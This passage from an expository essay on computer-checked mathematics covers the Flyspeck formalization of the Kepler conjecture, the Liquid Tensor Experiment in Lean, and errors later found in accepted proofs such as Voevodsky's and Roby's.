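The most serious gap was in the argument for Hales's "main estimate". The original proof represents a ball's neighbours as dots on a sphere, joined by lines that divide the sphere into regions. The main estimate bounds what each region can contribute to the score. Its proof assumes that the border of a region is a simple polygon, a single loop that doesn't touch itself, but some regions have more complicated borders. For example, a triangle of dots might sit inside a larger region without any line connecting it to the outer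 border.

Hales had dealt with such a triangle by sliding it, without changing its shape, until one of its dots was close enough to another for a new line to connect them. Sliding doesn't change the score, so he could repeat this until every region was a simple polygon. But he had overlooked that a moving ball might first hit a ball on the far side of an existing line. The slide would then have to stop before the region became a simple polygon, leaving the estimate unproved for that region.

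The repair takes about 13 pages. It supposes that two balls collide in this way, with one or more lines running between them, and derives a contradiction in each case, because either the distances are impossible or the two balls were already connected. The original claim was correct, but the published argument didn't establish it. The gap came to light while Hales was preparing the blueprint, through the slow, explicit rewriting that formalization requires of people, not through the kernel's checking.

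The formal work on the graphs caught a different kind of error, a bug in a shortcut that the Java program used for symmetrical graphs. The original proof happened never to run the faulty code, so its list was complete. But the bug caused an early draft of the blueprint to miss two graphs, which left a gap because the draft did not rule out the counterexamples those graphs might represent.

The team corrected hundreds of small errors, none of which invalidated the theorem or the overall strategy. The referees had said the approach was essentially correct, and this judgment has held up well. But the formal proof follows the blueprint, so it doesn't certify the proof that the *Annals* accepted. For example, Hales replaced all the nonlinear inequalities, and nobody has formally checked the old ones. The 1998 proof may still contain errors that no one will have a reason to look for.

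### The joins between the parts

In 2010 the team still hoped to finish with a complete proof in a single proof assistant. What it has instead is the following theorem in HOL Light, which covers the text and the linear programs:

```
|- the_nonlinear_inequalities /\ import_tame_classification
   ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

Here `/\` means "and" and `==>` means "implies". The theorem says that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. The HOL Light session that proves this theorem doesn't prove those two conditions. If either were false, the theorem would hold vacuously, like the version of Fermat's Last Theorem with its hypotheses the wrong way round.

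The condition about the graphs was proved in Isabelle. Hales translated its statement and all the definitions it uses into HOL Light by hand, and HOL Light accepts the translated statement without proof. Sean McLaughlin had written a tool to translate proofs automatically, but nobody maintained it, and the step where Isabelle runs a program would have needed reworking anyway.

Only some translation mistakes would matter. HOL Light proves that a counterexample would produce a tame graph, and it takes the claim that every tame graph is on the list from Isabelle. If Hales had accidentally made the definition of "tame" stricter in HOL Light than in Isabelle, the claim about the list would still be true. If he had made it looser, HOL Light would count some graphs as tame that Isabelle's search did not cover, and a counterexample could produce one of those graphs. Losing a graph from the list would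 be just as bad, but both systems generate their lists from the same file.

In the official account, Hales and colleagues call this translation "our single greatest vulnerability to error", though they add that it only required rote copying. They also argue that the difference between the two systems' logics doesn't matter. No graph on the list has more than 15 nodes, so one could in principle write out the whole claim as an enormous but finite set of cases, and any consistent system would give the same answer. This is a convincing argument about the logics, but it doesn't rule out a wrongly copied definition.

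In his retrospective, Hales more bluntly calls the translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". He also regrets trying to verify old code at all, because he had to prove facts in HOL Light about the third successive translation of a Java program he had written without formalization in mind. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and Harrison made a second translation with more help from software, and Solovyev's experiments suggested that HOL Light could check the whole list in about 3,000 hours. Someone still needed to check that the two translations agreed.

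The team did prove the other condition, the nonlinear inequalities, in HOL Light, but split the proof into more than 23,000 pieces and ran them in about 600 separate sessions. HOL Light cannot pass a theorem from one session to another without proving it again, so the team built a modified version that accepts a theorem if another session has recorded a proof of it. The record is a short code calculated from the theorem and every definition and axiom behind it, so the codes would not match if two sessions defined π differently.

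This is a sensible way to catch missing pieces and conflicting definitions, but an auditor also has to check the modified version. The codes protect better against accidents than against fraud because they use a method called MD5, and people know how to construct two different texts with the same MD5 code.

### Who checked the formal proof

Adams complained in his writing on auditing that the big formal proofs had received little or no independent scrutiny. People could download and run the files, but watching hundreds of screens of output go by is not much of a check. Any part of the trusted base might be wrong, from the final statement to the proof assistant. HOL Light scripts are ordinary programs, so a malicious script could tamper with the system or with how it displays a theorem.

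Adams thinks an auditor must assume malicious intent and can't dismiss a problem just because nobody would make such a mistake innocently. This caution made some sense even for a group of mathematicians, because Flyspeck paid contributors for scripts that HOL Light accepted, which is much the same incentive as a proof reward. Hales limited the opportunities for abuse by fixing the statements in advance, banning new axioms and running the scripts himself.

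Adams also checked the proof independently. He used an adapted version of HOL Light to record and export its basic inferences, then replayed them in a bare copy of HOL Light and in HOL Zero, a proof assistant he had designed to be especially trustworthy. Both accepted the proof. The recorded proof runs in about 40 minutes instead of five hours, because the computer no longer has to search for the steps.

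The HOL Zero replay confirms the text part of the proof, which was the largest, but not the computer calculations or the hand translation. The theorem that Adams exported takes all three bodies of calculation as conditions, even the linear programs. The claim in the official account that the replay "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof" is therefore too strong.

The main evidence for those parts is that other people have run them again. Radboud University repeated all the nonlinear inequalities in October 2014, using about 9,370 processor-hours, and got identical results. Hales says that at least three groups have checked every part: his own team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Urban, like Adams, is a co-author of the official account, so the referee was the only outsider among the three.

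The journal took from November 2014 to December 2016 to accept the official account. Its referees could check the proof much better than the *Annals* panel could, because re-running a formal proof checks every inference again. They still had to judge whether the formal statement matched the Kepler conjecture. The team had made this easier by counting balls instead of measuring volumes, which kept the statement short. It also proved a theorem in HOL Light that lists, within a page, facts showing that the basic definitions behave as expected. One of these facts is that π/4 is within 1/(2*n* + 3) of the sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … up to the term with denominator 2*n* + 1.

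Lean users have also taken an interest in Adams's method. In *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, Chow (2025) asked on a Lean discussion forum how to export a Lean 4 proof and check it with separate software. He worried that this software might use the same arithmetic library as the original checker, so a bug in the library could affect both.

### Twenty person-years

Hales predicted in 2003 that the project would take about 20 person-years, and it took roughly that much work. For a 300-page text, that is three and a half weeks per page, compared with his estimate of one week for a page of textbook mathematics. The per-page figure for Flyspeck is somewhat inflated, because the 20 person-years also include the work on the computer calculations.

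Two other major proofs had been formalized before the Kepler proof, both in the proof assistant Coq and in projects led by Gonthier. One was of the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. The theorem's first proof, in 1976, was controversial because it relied on a computer, and Gonthier worked from a shorter version published in 1996. The other was of the odd order theorem of Walter Feit and John Thompson, which concerns finite groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. By this theorem, every group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that it can be built up in stages from commutative groups. The paper on its formalization has more than ten authors. The figures below come from Adams, who leaves out comments and blank lines.

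| | Four colour theorem | Odd order theorem | Kepler conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the informal proof | 1996 | 1962 | 1998 |
| Pages of text | 43 | 250 | 300 |
| Lines of program | 2,500 | none | 40,000 |
| Formal proof finished | 2005 | 2012 | 2014 |
| Lines of formal proof | 50,000 | 130,000 | 500,000 |
| Proof assistant | Coq | Coq | HOL Light and Isabelle |
| Effort | several person-years | several person-years | about 20 person-years |

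The odd order theorem needed about 520 lines of formal proof per page of text, the four colour theorem about 1,160 and the Kepler conjecture about 1,670. Lines in different systems aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that the last two figures are higher, since those proofs depend on programs that the page counts leave out. The odd order theorem is probably the best guide to how much formal proof conventional mathematics needed at the time.

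Flyspeck looks less reusable than the odd order project, which led to a well-organized general library. Hales's team proved most of its lemmas in the narrow form that the Kepler proof required, and at one point it had three slightly different libraries for handling lists. *Partial answers to some old questions about proof assistants*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, cites Flyspeck as confirmation that managing a large body of formal proofs is a serious problem in its own right.

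On another mailing list, Rich called the Kepler conjecture "a very expensive theorem" in *report on proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. In October 2014, Hendrik Boom said that people commonly shrug at the effort behind projects like this one because nobody had doubted the theorem. Arthan (2014) replied in *formal proofs* that Kepler "knew" it was true as well, and quoted MacPherson's letter about the referees who had run out of energy.

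Arthan's reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Kepler had no proof, whereas by 2014 there was a published one that experts had studied for years. Flyspeck can't have made anyone much more confident that the densest packing fills π/√18 of space. If that was its only purpose, 20 person-years was far too much work.

Before Flyspeck, the proof depended on tens of thousands of lines of code that no outsider had verified, and on a written argument with a 13-page gap. Afterwards, anyone with enough computing time could check the calculations, and the remaining doubts were limited to a few parts that a person can inspect, such as the hand translation. The referees had already spent years trying to get this far by reading, so no easier method was available.

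The inequality about the weights of neighbouring balls also helped settle two other open problems in geometry, Bezdek's strong dodecahedral conjecture and Fejes Tóth's contact conjecture. Other projects can use Harrison's library and Solovyev's tools for inequalities, and researchers have used the Flyspeck proofs to train programs that search for proofs.

Part of the effort also came from doing this for the first time. When the project started, it was unclear whether a proof assistant could handle calculations on this scale. Flyspeck showed that one could, which helped everyone who later tried a large formalization, because they didn't have to settle the question again. Flyspeck is still not a model for ordinary papers, because referees can usually finish reading those, and formalizing one with the tools of 2014 would have taken far more work than the research itself.

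## The Liquid Tensor Experiment, 2020 to 2022

On 5 December 2020 Peter Scholze, a number theorist at the University of Bonn, challenged Lean users to formalize a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had recently proved. He issued the challenge in *Liquid tensor experiment*, a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog. Scholze had doubts about the proof himself, whereas Hales had turned to a proof assistant because referees could not finish checking his. About 15 people took up the challenge. They finished the part that worried Scholze in under six months and the full theorem on 14 July 2022.

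### An author's doubts

According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, Scholze worked out the proof during one week of July 2019, almost entirely in his head. By Thursday only one piece was missing. He finished on Friday despite a hangover, because he feared he could not rebuild the argument in his mind after a weekend away. He wrote it down that November.

A year later he still had "some small lingering doubts". He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were working through the new theory, but all the ones he knew of had stopped before this proof. He also worried that he could convince people with a wrong argument. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in the selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and some top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of another conjecture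 before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

Scholze also worried that people would rely on the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake might never be found. Wiles's proof was safer in this respect because others adapted its methods, whereas Scholze's theorem is meant to let people cite it and forget the difficult analysis behind it. Scholze wrote that being 99.9 percent sure was not enough, though the Kepler referees had reported being only 99 percent sure.

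Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, had asked Scholze to explain publicly why the check mattered. Other mathematicians were apparently more ready to trust the proof than Scholze was. Commelin expected to spend a year or more on the check and feared that nobody would then care about the result, because they already believed the theorem on the strength of Scholze's name.

### What the theorem says

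Clausen and Scholze want to replace topological spaces, the standard way of describing which points lie close together, with what they call condensed sets. Topological spaces work badly with algebra. For example, the real numbers can be given their usual notion of closeness, or one in which every number is isolated from all the others. Sending each number to itself gives a continuous, one-to-one map from the isolated version onto the usual one. In ordinary algebra, such a map would show that the two groups are the same. Here they are different because the map back is not continuous, and the usual algebraic tests don't detect this.

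Condensed sets are defined using profinite sets, which are limits of finite sets. The infinite strings of decimal digits form a profinite set, because cutting every string off after a fixed number of digits leaves only finitely many possibilities. You get the interval from 0 to 1 by gluing together strings that represent the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…. To describe a condensed set, you specify the maps into it from each profinite set. A condensed abelian group is a condensed set whose elements you can add. The difference between the two versions of the real numbers is itself a condensed abelian group.

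The theorem concerns two real numbers, *p*′ and *p*, with 0 < *p*′ < *p* ≤ 1. If *S* is any profinite set and *V* any *p*-Banach space, then

Extⁱ(M(*S*), *V*) = 0 for every *i* ≥ 1,

where M(*S*) is the space of *p*′-measures on *S*.

A *p*-Banach space is a complete space of vectors with a notion of size, where multiplying a vector by a number *a* multiplies its size by |*a*| to the power *p*. When *p* = 1, this is an ordinary Banach space, a basic object of analysis. The plane becomes a *p*-Banach space with *p* = 1/2 if the point (*x*, *y*) has size √|*x*| + √|*y*|. The points of size at most 1 then form a star with four tips and sides that curve inwards. The star contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, whose size is about 1.41. It is therefore nonconvex, meaning that it leaves out part of the line between two of its own points. Most analysts prefer to work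 with convex shapes.

A *p*′-measure spreads positive and negative weights over *S*. If *S* is the set of digit strings, the measure gives a weight to each of the ten groups of strings with the same first digit, then to each of the hundred groups with the same first two digits, and so on. The weights of the smaller groups add up to the weight of the larger group that contains them. At every stage, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power *p*′, must stay below the same bound. An even spread breaks this rule for *p*′ = 1/2 because the sum keeps growing. A hundred groups of weight 0.01 contribute 0.1 each, for a total of 10, and ten thousand groups of weight 0.0001 contribute 0.01 each, for a total of 100.

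Ext¹(*A*, *B*) records the ways to build a larger group that contains *B* and leaves *A* when you divide by *B*. It is zero if the only way is to put *A* and *B* side by side. For example, let *A* and *B* both be the ordinary group of integers modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. You can put them side by side, or you can use the integers modulo 4, where 0 and 2 form a copy of *B*, so Ext¹ has two elements. The higher groups Ext², Ext³ and so on record more complicated constructions of a similar kind. By the theorem, all of these groups, including Ext¹, are zero when *A* is a space of *p*′-measures and *B* is a *p*-Banach space, so the only way to build a larger group from the two is to put them side by side.

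The theorem leaves a gap between *p*′ and *p* because Clausen and Scholze's first approach, which used ordinary Banach spaces and measures, failed. It failed because of the Ribe extension, a known example that combines two Banach spaces into something that isn't a Banach space.

The theorem gives the real numbers a notion of completeness, called *p*-liquid, that works well with algebra. In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, Commelin and Topaz (2023) note that this notion has already led to algebraic proofs of results in geometry that used to need analysis. If the theorem were false, condensed sets would not work this way over the real numbers, and Scholze would have to give up his claim that they should replace topological spaces. The team formalized the theorem, which is a statement about Ext groups. The challenge left out the step from this statement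 to the theory of liquid vector spaces. Scholze described that step as "not completely obvious, but very safe".

### The first stage

The real numbers, unlike profinite sets, aren't built from finite pieces. Scholze's proof therefore replaces real numbers with series of the form Σ *aₙTⁿ* with integer coefficients, which are like decimal expansions whose digits can be any integers. Setting *T* to 1/10 turns a series into a real number. Different series can give the same number; for example, 10*T* and 1 both give 1. The series within a given size limit form a profinite set, because each coefficient has only finitely many possible values.

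The central step of the proof is Theorem 9.4 in Scholze's lecture notes. It concerns chains of groups with maps from each group to the next, where every element has a size. Roughly, the theorem is that if the next map sends an element almost to zero, then the element is close to one that came from the previous group. "Almost" and "close" depend on several constants, and the same constants must work for every finite set *S* and every permitted *V*.

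The order in which the proof chooses its constants matters. For example, for every number there is a larger one, but no single number is larger than every number. The version of the theorem that Scholze proved by induction alternates "for every" and "there exists" six times. He thought it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved. He told Quanta that it was hard to know which parts of the proof would be affected, and by how much, if one of the constants changed.

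Commelin chose Theorem 9.4 as the first target because it was the part Scholze was unsure of. After about a month, he, Adam Topaz and Buzzard had formalized the statement, and he opened the project to others on 20 January 2021. In the discussion *liquid tensor experiment*, which Commelin (2021) started, Riccardo Brasca wrote that many people, like him, were ready to contribute but unsure where to start on something so large. Commelin suggested Lemma 9.7. Scholze confirmed that contributors needed to read only one lecture, its appendix, and one appendix to the previous lecture. Buzzard asked for a more detailed proof on paper.

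That detailed proof became the blueprint, which Scholze, Commelin and Massot (2023) published as *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment*. Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded the lecture notes, and Massot's software linked each statement to its formal version. The software also drew a graph of how the results depended on one another, so people could see what was finished and what they could work on next. In May, for instance, Commelin asked for help with Gordan's lemma, a well-known fact about points with whole-number coordinates in a cone. Bhavik Mehta, a Cambridge graduate student who worked on related geometry, formalized it in a week.

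Hales had also divided Flyspeck into lemmas that different people could prove. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, people often used a result before anyone had proved it. Commelin and Topaz describe `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, as a debt. Suppose one person states that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category and puts `sorry` in place of the proof. The statement means that the standard tools for chains of groups work for condensed abelian groups, so everyone else can start using those tools. Someone can later split the claim into smaller ones, such as that maps have kernels, and leave a `sorry` in each for others to fill in. Lean checks throughout that the pieces fit together.

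This is the same use of black boxes that worried Scholze, but Lean tracks every `sorry` behind a theorem, so nobody could forget which claims were still unproved. If a placeholder stood for a false claim, though, the team might discover this only after building a lot on top of it.

In *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, Commelin told an audience that contributors didn't need to understand the big picture. He admitted that his own attempts to understand the proof on paper had "all failed dramatically". Scholze had a similar problem with his own proof, because he could not keep all the objects in his head at once. With Lean, Commelin could concentrate on one lemma, finish it and stop thinking about its details, and his understanding of the whole grew as the project went on. After the first stage, Scholze guessed that only the authors, Commelin and the computer understood the proof.

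The team finished formalizing Theorem 9.4 on the night of 28 to 29 May 2021. Lean had accepted a corrected proof of that one theorem, but not yet the final statement about Ext groups. Quanta overstated the result when it reported that Lean had verified Scholze's work as "100% correct".

### What changed in the mathematics

Scholze reviewed the first stage in a second blog post in June 2021. *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin 2023) quotes him as saying that the proof in his notes had been correct "up to some usual slight imprecisions", but one of these had him "sweating a little bit" for a day. It concerned quotients, where one element stands for many elements of a larger space. The size of that element is the greatest lower bound of their sizes, but there may be none with exactly that size, so an argument can't simply pick one. Fixing this took only very minor changes.

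The team also quickly corrected a problem with one of the hypotheses in Lemma 9.6 and an imprecision around an earlier proposition. Scholze said he had been worried about this kind of thing because the proof "walks a fine line" and might have failed if a step had needed very different constants. A referee might well have passed over such steps as routine.

As with Flyspeck, much of the benefit came from people rewriting the proof explicitly. Scholze saw the team follow his manuscript line by line and catch small slips as they translated it. He said this had "radically changed" his confidence in the argument.

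The project also removed the proof's dependence on Breen–Deligne resolutions, which Scholze's notes used to replace an abelian group with a chain of simpler groups. Proving that these resolutions exist requires technical results from homotopy theory, a branch of topology, and nobody had formalized those results in Lean. Commelin wrote down the properties that the proof used and found that an easier construction would do. It has to work in the same way for every group and turn two copies of a group into two copies of its chain, up to a suitable kind of deformation.

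MacLane's *Q*′ construction is much more elementary and has both properties. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a progress report written between the two stages, reports that the team needed an extra lemma to use it. The lemma states that if all the Ext groups between *Q*′(*A*) and *B* vanish, then so do all those between *A* and *B*. The team knew of no published proof. Work on the project also answered a question that Scholze had left open in his notes.

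Scholze says he learned from the project why his own proof works. He had moved from real numbers to series with integer coefficients for technical reasons. While the team worked out the convex geometry it needed, including Gordan's lemma, he realized that this move turns a nonconvex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the integers.

In March 2021 Scholze explained the difference in terms of travel. The places you can reach by car in a given time form roughly a disc, whereas by bus, train and plane you can reach some distant cities but not all the places in between. He asked on a mathematics website whether analysts knew this method. When it seemed that Terence Tao did not, Scholze half-joked that a fatal mistake was now about ten times likelier. Topaz replied that ten times an arbitrarily small chance is still arbitrarily small.

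### Why the second stage took longer

After the first stage, Scholze had no remaining doubts about the main proof. The team then spent more than a year getting from Theorem 9.4 to the full theorem, which mostly required formalizing standard theory that a paper could cite in a sentence.

Most of this theory did not yet exist in Lean. To define the Ext groups in the final theorem without placeholders, the team needed a general theory of such groups and a proof that it applied to condensed abelian groups. Scott Morrison supplied the general definition, and Topaz proved that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category. Brasca and Topaz formalized the snake lemma, a textbook result about chains of groups, and Andrew Yang worked on ways to manipulate whole chains. Filippo Nuccio formalized the results that connect real-valued measures with measures whose values are series.

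The team sometimes had to rebuild finished work. Its first version of Ext took single groups as inputs, but the proof later needed one that took whole chains. The change had a limited effect on other files because most of them used only general properties of Ext, such as its value in degree zero. Lean also flagged every proof that no longer worked. Commelin still called some of these changes painful.

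A mathematician's sense of which step is difficult is therefore a poor guide to how long that step takes to formalize. The first stage involved stating and checking a delicate argument, but Scholze expected it to need mostly undergraduate mathematics. The second stage was safe and well understood, but it needed much graduate-level theory that the library lacked.

Scholze later said that the second stage had not added to his confidence, which was already at 100 percent. For him, the check had served its purpose by May 2021. Readers outside the project gained more from the second stage, because Theorem 9.4 is so technical that few people would know what follows from it. The final result is also one theorem in one proof assistant, without the hand translation that connects the parts of Flyspeck.

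### Testing the definitions

In the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022), the conclusion of the final theorem takes up a single line of Lean:

```
∀ i > 0, Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0
```

Here `ℳ_{p'} S` is the space of measures. The preceding lines introduce the two numbers with their conditions and give `S` the type `Profinite` and `V` the type `pBanach`. The team put the whole statement in a short file called `challenge.lean`, using notation that makes it look almost the same as Scholze's. A reader who knows the mathematics can compare the two statements in a minute, but the notation hides some details, and the comparison doesn't guarantee that `Ext` or `pBanach` means what it should.

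A reader can check the few definitions involved in Fermat's Last Theorem. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022) reports that the statement and proof of the liquid theorem together use 5,012 definitions. Commelin and Topaz say the main result depends on several thousand. Most of them come from mathlib, where other people use them and may notice mistakes, but some of the most important were new. Commelin thought checking them all by hand was unrealistic.

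After finishing, the team joked that it might have accidentally defined Ext to be zero, which would make the theorem true but worthless. A mistake that made every condensed abelian group trivial would have the same effect. The team responded with a folder of tests, which the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains. The folder has five short files, each about one of the main objects in the theorem's statement, written for mathematicians with little experience of Lean.

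Some of the tests fully determine an object. One file proves that Lean's real numbers form an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and that any other such field is the same apart from the names of its elements. A wrong definition of the real numbers could not pass both tests. Another file shows that Lean's profinite sets are exactly the topological spaces with the three properties that define them in textbooks. For the measures, the team proved that its construction agrees with a second description in terms of functions on *S*.

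Other tests rule out particular mistakes. One file constructs a *p*-Banach space from infinite sequences of real numbers, so the theorem can't be vacuous for lack of such spaces. The same file shows that the maps from a profinite set into the condensed version of a *p*-Banach space *V* are the continuous functions from that set to *V*. Taking *V* to be the space of sequences shows that at least some condensed abelian groups are not trivial.

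For Ext, the team first solved a standard beginner's exercise, proving that Ext¹ of the integers modulo *n* with themselves is again the integers modulo *n*. For *n* = 2, this gives the two elements in the example above. The proof would be impossible if Ext were always zero. The team also proved that Ext has a universal property, which determines all the Ext groups from the one in degree zero. The exercise is easier to understand, but the universal property is much stronger evidence that the definition is correct, because a wrong definition could give the right answer in one example.

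Commelin and Topaz compare this with the saying that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is a duck. They accept that such reasoning is not a proof. But a reader has to apply it only to the definitions in the final statement, because Lean checks the proof. The tests are also much shorter than the definitions, which depend on thousands of other definitions.

A test is itself a formal statement, so someone still has to read it and decide whether it describes the right behaviour. Commelin also points out that some intermediate statements contain invisible characters that trigger automatic steps. The team used these characters to keep the statements readable, but they mean a reader may not see everything a statement contains. An outsider can guard against this by examining the definitions with Lean's own commands.

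Scholze also thought it was unfeasible to check all the definitions, but he relied on different evidence. He found it easier to convince himself that the formal proof contained enough ideas to prove the theorem. This is reasonable, because if Ext were zero by accident, nobody would have needed Theorem 9.4. But the argument works best for someone who knows the proof and watched honest people translate it. Commelin and Topaz similarly say that accidental triviality is rare because human authors have the right objects in mind while they write. That gives little protection when software produces definitions and statements in bulk and nobody reads them, whereas a universal property is equally good evidence whoever wrote the definition.

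### People, months and lines

The project took just over 19 months, including less than six for the first stage. The official announcement names Commelin as leader, Topaz as a major contributor, 16 other people who worked on the formalization and six more who gave technical help. Scholze answered questions throughout. Commelin had a research position from the German Research Foundation to work on the project, while many others contributed alongside their own work. These figures don't include hours worked, so the labour is hard to compare with Flyspeck's 20 person-years.

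Ben Toner counted 90,967 lines in the project two days after its completion, in a discussion that Commelin (2022) opened under the title *blogpost*. Without blank lines and comments there were 72,661, about a seventh of Flyspeck's 500,000. Brasca counted 24,780 definitions, theorems and other named items that the theorem depends on. Only 5,525 of them were new to the project, and nearly all the rest came from mathlib. Without that library, the project would have been several times larger.

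More than 32,000 lines were general mathematics that belonged in mathlib. The team first tried to move this material there during the project, but could not do so while also working on the proof. By September 2022 people were slowly transferring it. The project produced more reusable mathematics than Flyspeck, whose lemmas were narrow, but making it available took further work.

A formal proof also needs maintenance. Mathlib changes constantly, and Brasca warned that code tied to an old version would "rot". Updating the project after six months was very difficult and took several steps. The project's page *lean liquid* explains that the team wrote everything in Lean 3 because Lean 4 did not yet have the necessary library. The finished proof can still be checked with the software of its time, but anyone who wants to build on it in a current version has to keep updating it.

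## Errors found in accepted proofs

The Liquid Tensor Experiment team verified Scholze's proof "with only minor corrections", according to a presentation from Lean (2026). Other accepted proofs have needed much larger repairs, and a few published theorems are false. Counting errors would give a typing mistake the same weight as a false theorem, so it helps to sort errors into four kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | Repair |
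|---|---|---|
| Misprint | A misplaced decimal point in the Kepler proof | Correct the number |
| Gap that a specialist fills at once | Scholze's imprecision about sizes in quotients | Very minor changes, after a day of worry |
| False lemma under a true theorem | A lemma in Vladimir Voevodsky's work on motivic cohomology | A weaker lemma that was still strong enough |
| False theorem | A test for stability in a model with two Higgs fields | A different test |

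Some errors fall between these kinds. The Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem are both true, for instance, but no specialist could have immediately filled the main gaps in their first proofs. Mathematicians also often can't classify an error when they find it, because nobody knows whether the theorem is true until someone repairs the proof or finds a counterexample.

### Voevodsky's two errors

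Vladimir Voevodsky won the Fields Medal in 2002 for his work on motivic cohomology, which uses methods from topology to study polynomial equations. Early in his career he published a false lemma and a false theorem, and neither error was noticed for years.

Voevodsky wrote a technical paper in 1992 and 1993 that much of a new field relied on. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, and none of them saw a problem. In 1999 and 2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material in Princeton while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

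Voevodsky attributed this to habit rather than bad luck. He thought people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. The editors and referees Greiffenhagen interviewed described much the same habits.

The false theorem was in a 1991 paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov about using algebra to describe the shape of a space. The algebra records the paths between points, the ways of deforming one path into another, the ways of deforming those deformations, and so on. If you join three paths end to end, the result depends slightly on which two you join first, although you can deform one result into the other. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a stricter algebra, in which the two results are equal and similar rules also hold exactly, can still describe the shape of every space.

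In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that this is impossible even for an ordinary sphere. He had a counterexample but had not found the mistake in the proof. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013, 22 years after it appeared and 15 after Simpson's counterexample. In *Publications*, an online list of his papers, Voevodsky warns that the theorem is false and that the error "probably lies in the proof of Lemma 3.4".

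A proof assistant would probably have exposed the mistake much sooner, because an attempt to formalize a false theorem must fail at some step. The authors could then have examined that step instead of having to choose between their own proof and Simpson's.

No proof assistant found either error, but the errors are a large part of why Voevodsky took up formalization. SciLogs' *Voevodsky and Proof Assistants* reports that he came to believe research under time pressure easily leaves unnoticed flaws. *The mathematician and Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky on using automated proof assistants* quotes a March 2014 talk in which he said he now worked with a proof assistant and no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes. His experience shows how long an error can last in a field full of capable readers, but not how common such errors are, since few mathematicians have examined their own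 early papers so closely.

### The mistake about divided powers

Work connected with the project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uncovered an old mistake in the foundations of crystalline cohomology. Number theorists use this theory to study equations in systems such as the integers modulo a prime number, and it is one of the tools behind the proof. Kevin Buzzard reported the mistake on his blog in December 2024.

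Crystalline cohomology needs a substitute for the expression *x*ⁿ/*n*!. In the integers modulo 2, you cannot divide by 2, so *x*²/2! makes no sense. A divided power structure supplies quantities γₙ(*x*) that follow the same rules as *x*ⁿ/*n*! without division. For example, *x*² = 2γ₂(*x*), which is meaningful even where 2 has no inverse.

In 1965 Norbert Roby published a general construction of the universal divided power algebra. It starts with a system of numbers *R* and a module *M*, a collection of things you can add together and multiply by numbers from *R*. Roby introduced a new symbol for each divided power of each element of *M* and imposed the required rules. The resulting algebra is written Γ_R(*M*).

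*Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) explains why it is hard to prove that this works. The algebra contains sums and products of the symbols, which also need divided powers. The rules determine how to calculate them, but you can write the same element in many ways, and it is far from obvious that they all give the same answer.

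Roby dealt with this by proving the result in an easier case and transferring it to the others. The transfer uses a rule about replacing the number system *R* with another one, *S*. The symbol ⊗ below stands for this replacement. The correct rule is

*S* ⊗ Γ_R(*M*) ≅ Γ_S(*S* ⊗ *M*),

which means that building the algebra and then changing the numbers gives the same result as changing the numbers in *M* first. In the proof of his Lemma 8, Roby instead used

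*S* ⊗ Γ_R(*M*) ≅ Γ_S(*M*),

where *M* on the right has not changed. He had proved the correct rule himself in an earlier paper and misquoted it.

A small example shows that the second formula is false. Let *R* be the real numbers, and let *S* and *M* both be the complex numbers. *M* has dimension two over the real numbers because every complex number combines 1 and *i*. Allowing complex multiples of these two elements leaves the dimension at two, but the complex numbers have dimension one over themselves. The simplest part of the algebra, which is a copy of *M*, therefore has dimension two on the left of the formula and one on the right.

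The theorem is true. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched a sound argument in an appendix to their book on crystalline cohomology, and Roby had given another proof in a later paper. The repair keeps Roby's main idea. It starts with polynomials that have integer coefficients and one variable for each element of *R*. These polynomials lie inside a larger system of fractions, where you can divide by *n*! and divided powers exist. The proof then shows that the results can be written without fractions, and carries the structure from the polynomials down to *R* and *M*.

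By December 2025, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had written about 10,500 new lines of Lean for this theory. They had formalized all of the repaired argument except one proposition about modules that have a basis, which they assumed as an axiom. The appendix by Berthelot and Ogus summarizes the constructions in 15 pages, but the full details take over 100.

The mistake remained in Roby's proof for nearly sixty years, even though a whole field depends on the result. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández say that specialists who use these constructions mostly treat them as black boxes, so there was little reason for anyone to reread the proof. Scholze had feared that a mistake in the proof of his liquid theorem could go unnoticed for the same reason.

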